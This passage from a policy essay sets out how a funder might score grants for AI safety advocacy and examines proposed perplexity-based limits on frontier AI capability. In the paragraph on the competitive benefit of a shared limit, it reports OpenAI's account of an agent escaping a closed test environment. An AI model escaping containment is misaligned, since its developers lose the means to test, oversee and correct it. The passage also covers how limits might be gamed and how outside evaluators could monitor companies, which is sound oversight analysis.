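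The funder should also give credit in stages that match the different meanings of adoption, from a signed pledge to a promise kept under pressure. In the worked example, the funder would credit 6 points once the safeguards and the law were in place, and treat the other 15 as a forecast. If the company later kept a promise under pressure, r would count in full and the total would rise to 36. If the company broke the promise, the total would stay at 6.

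This could leave slow work without funding, since advocates need salaries long before any company faces a hard test, and some companies may never face one. Grantees might also favour whatever earns points soonest. But payments needn't follow the same stages as the score. A funder can pay for several years of work in advance without concluding, or telling its board, that the work has already succeeded.

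When a company revises its framework, the funder should lower the grant's score until an outside reviewer has compared the versions, and then rescore it. The reduction should reflect the benefit lost, so the score should fall only a little if the company deletes a promise it would never have kept. Suppose a revision removes a pause commitment but adds public reporting that raises b from 10 to 14. The grant's new score is 7.2, which is a drop of 1.8 points if the funder had set k at 0.1 and 13.8 points if it had set k at 0.5.

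Marking down revisions could make companies reluctant to admit that a promise is unworkable. They might leave commitments they no longer follow in the text, or avoid strict ones in the first place. Something similar happened in farming when Global Animal Partnership raised its standards for pigs, and many of the producers on its lowest step moved to a rival scheme that required less space per pig. The rule is still worth applying, because a funder that ignores revisions will keep claiming credit for commitments that companies have removed.

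A funder that pays for adoption should also pay for tracking, because without it the funder can only guess k. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". About two thirds of the Founders Pledge money went to independent testing, on the argument that legal mandates without testing capacity "produce the appearance of safety rather than the substance". One of those grants, for $63,000, supports a public dashboard for comparing test results across models and companies. In the worked example, tracking is worth paying for if it could show whether k is above or below one third, since that decides whether to fund the advocacy again.

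A grant doesn't give a tracker access to company information, however. When Anthropic redacted the October 2026 assessment, METR kept the right to disclose that material was missing and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. A funder could make terms like these a condition of supporting a tracker. It should also keep the tracker's grant separate from the advocates' grant, since a funder that has paid for adoption has a reason to hope for good grades.

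### The capability limits proposed in late 2026

Funders can apply these rules to a new proposal that no one has adopted yet. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human control while AI development continues. Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

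The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose proposal Stanciuc (2026) had reported a week earlier in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

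Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It published its own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic is concerned that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

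A limit on a model's loss could miss large gains in capability. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit set just below GPT-4o's loss would have allowed o3.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a simple limit on pre-training perplexity would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development. They note that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because perplexity is at least a number.

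The proposal has earned very little so far under the scoring rule. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. There is no promise to obey yet, so the k × r term is zero. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh for a first proposal, but a fair warning about h if politicians treat the announcement as a safeguard.

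The companies have earned slightly less than b for disclosure. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for accepting a real disadvantage. Neither company's figures restrict what it may build.

The proposal could eventually be worth much more than a single company's framework. Anthropic gave up its general pause commitment largely because rivals would carry on. Developers would have less reason to disobey a limit that bound all the leading companies, so k might be higher for a shared limit than for one company's promise. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. That is some evidence that OpenAI will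 accept a loss, although the description of the cost is its own and no shared limit required the pause.

When deciding on a new grant, a funder also has to multiply by the chance of agreement. If there is a one-in-five chance that the leading companies agree on a limit, and a one-in-two chance that they then obey it when it hurts their interests, the first term is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or 10, rather than 50. The funder should compare that with what the same money could do for other proposals. For example, Amodei's second essay on pacing, as outlined in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), proposes putting testing, audits and a speed limit into law, along with outside evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access.

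A funder should write down the criteria for such a grant now, while it has nothing to defend. They would include a numerical first limit, a common set of test texts that no company had trained on, a second measure that captures reinforcement learning, and a named body to do the measuring. They should also define the milestone that lets companies move past the limit. Pachocki's version of this milestone depends on people's ability to understand and monitor what models do, which is much harder to measure than perplexity.

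A funder would then give a little credit for published loss curves and more for a signed numerical limit. It should withhold most of the credit until a company has a model ready to train that would exceed the limit, and holds off on training it.

Tracking would have to start earlier, because outsiders can't calculate the perplexity of a model they have never seen. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and follow measures such as how much AI research is done by AI. If OpenAI and Anthropic's other rivals admitted the same evaluators, someone could compare the companies on equal terms.

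The rule about revisions needs adapting, because OpenAI intends the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A higher limit would not in itself be a retreat. The funder should check whether the companies reached the agreed milestone before raising the limit, and whether someone outside them confirmed it. If they raise the limit without that confirmation, the funder should withdraw the credit it gave for the old one.
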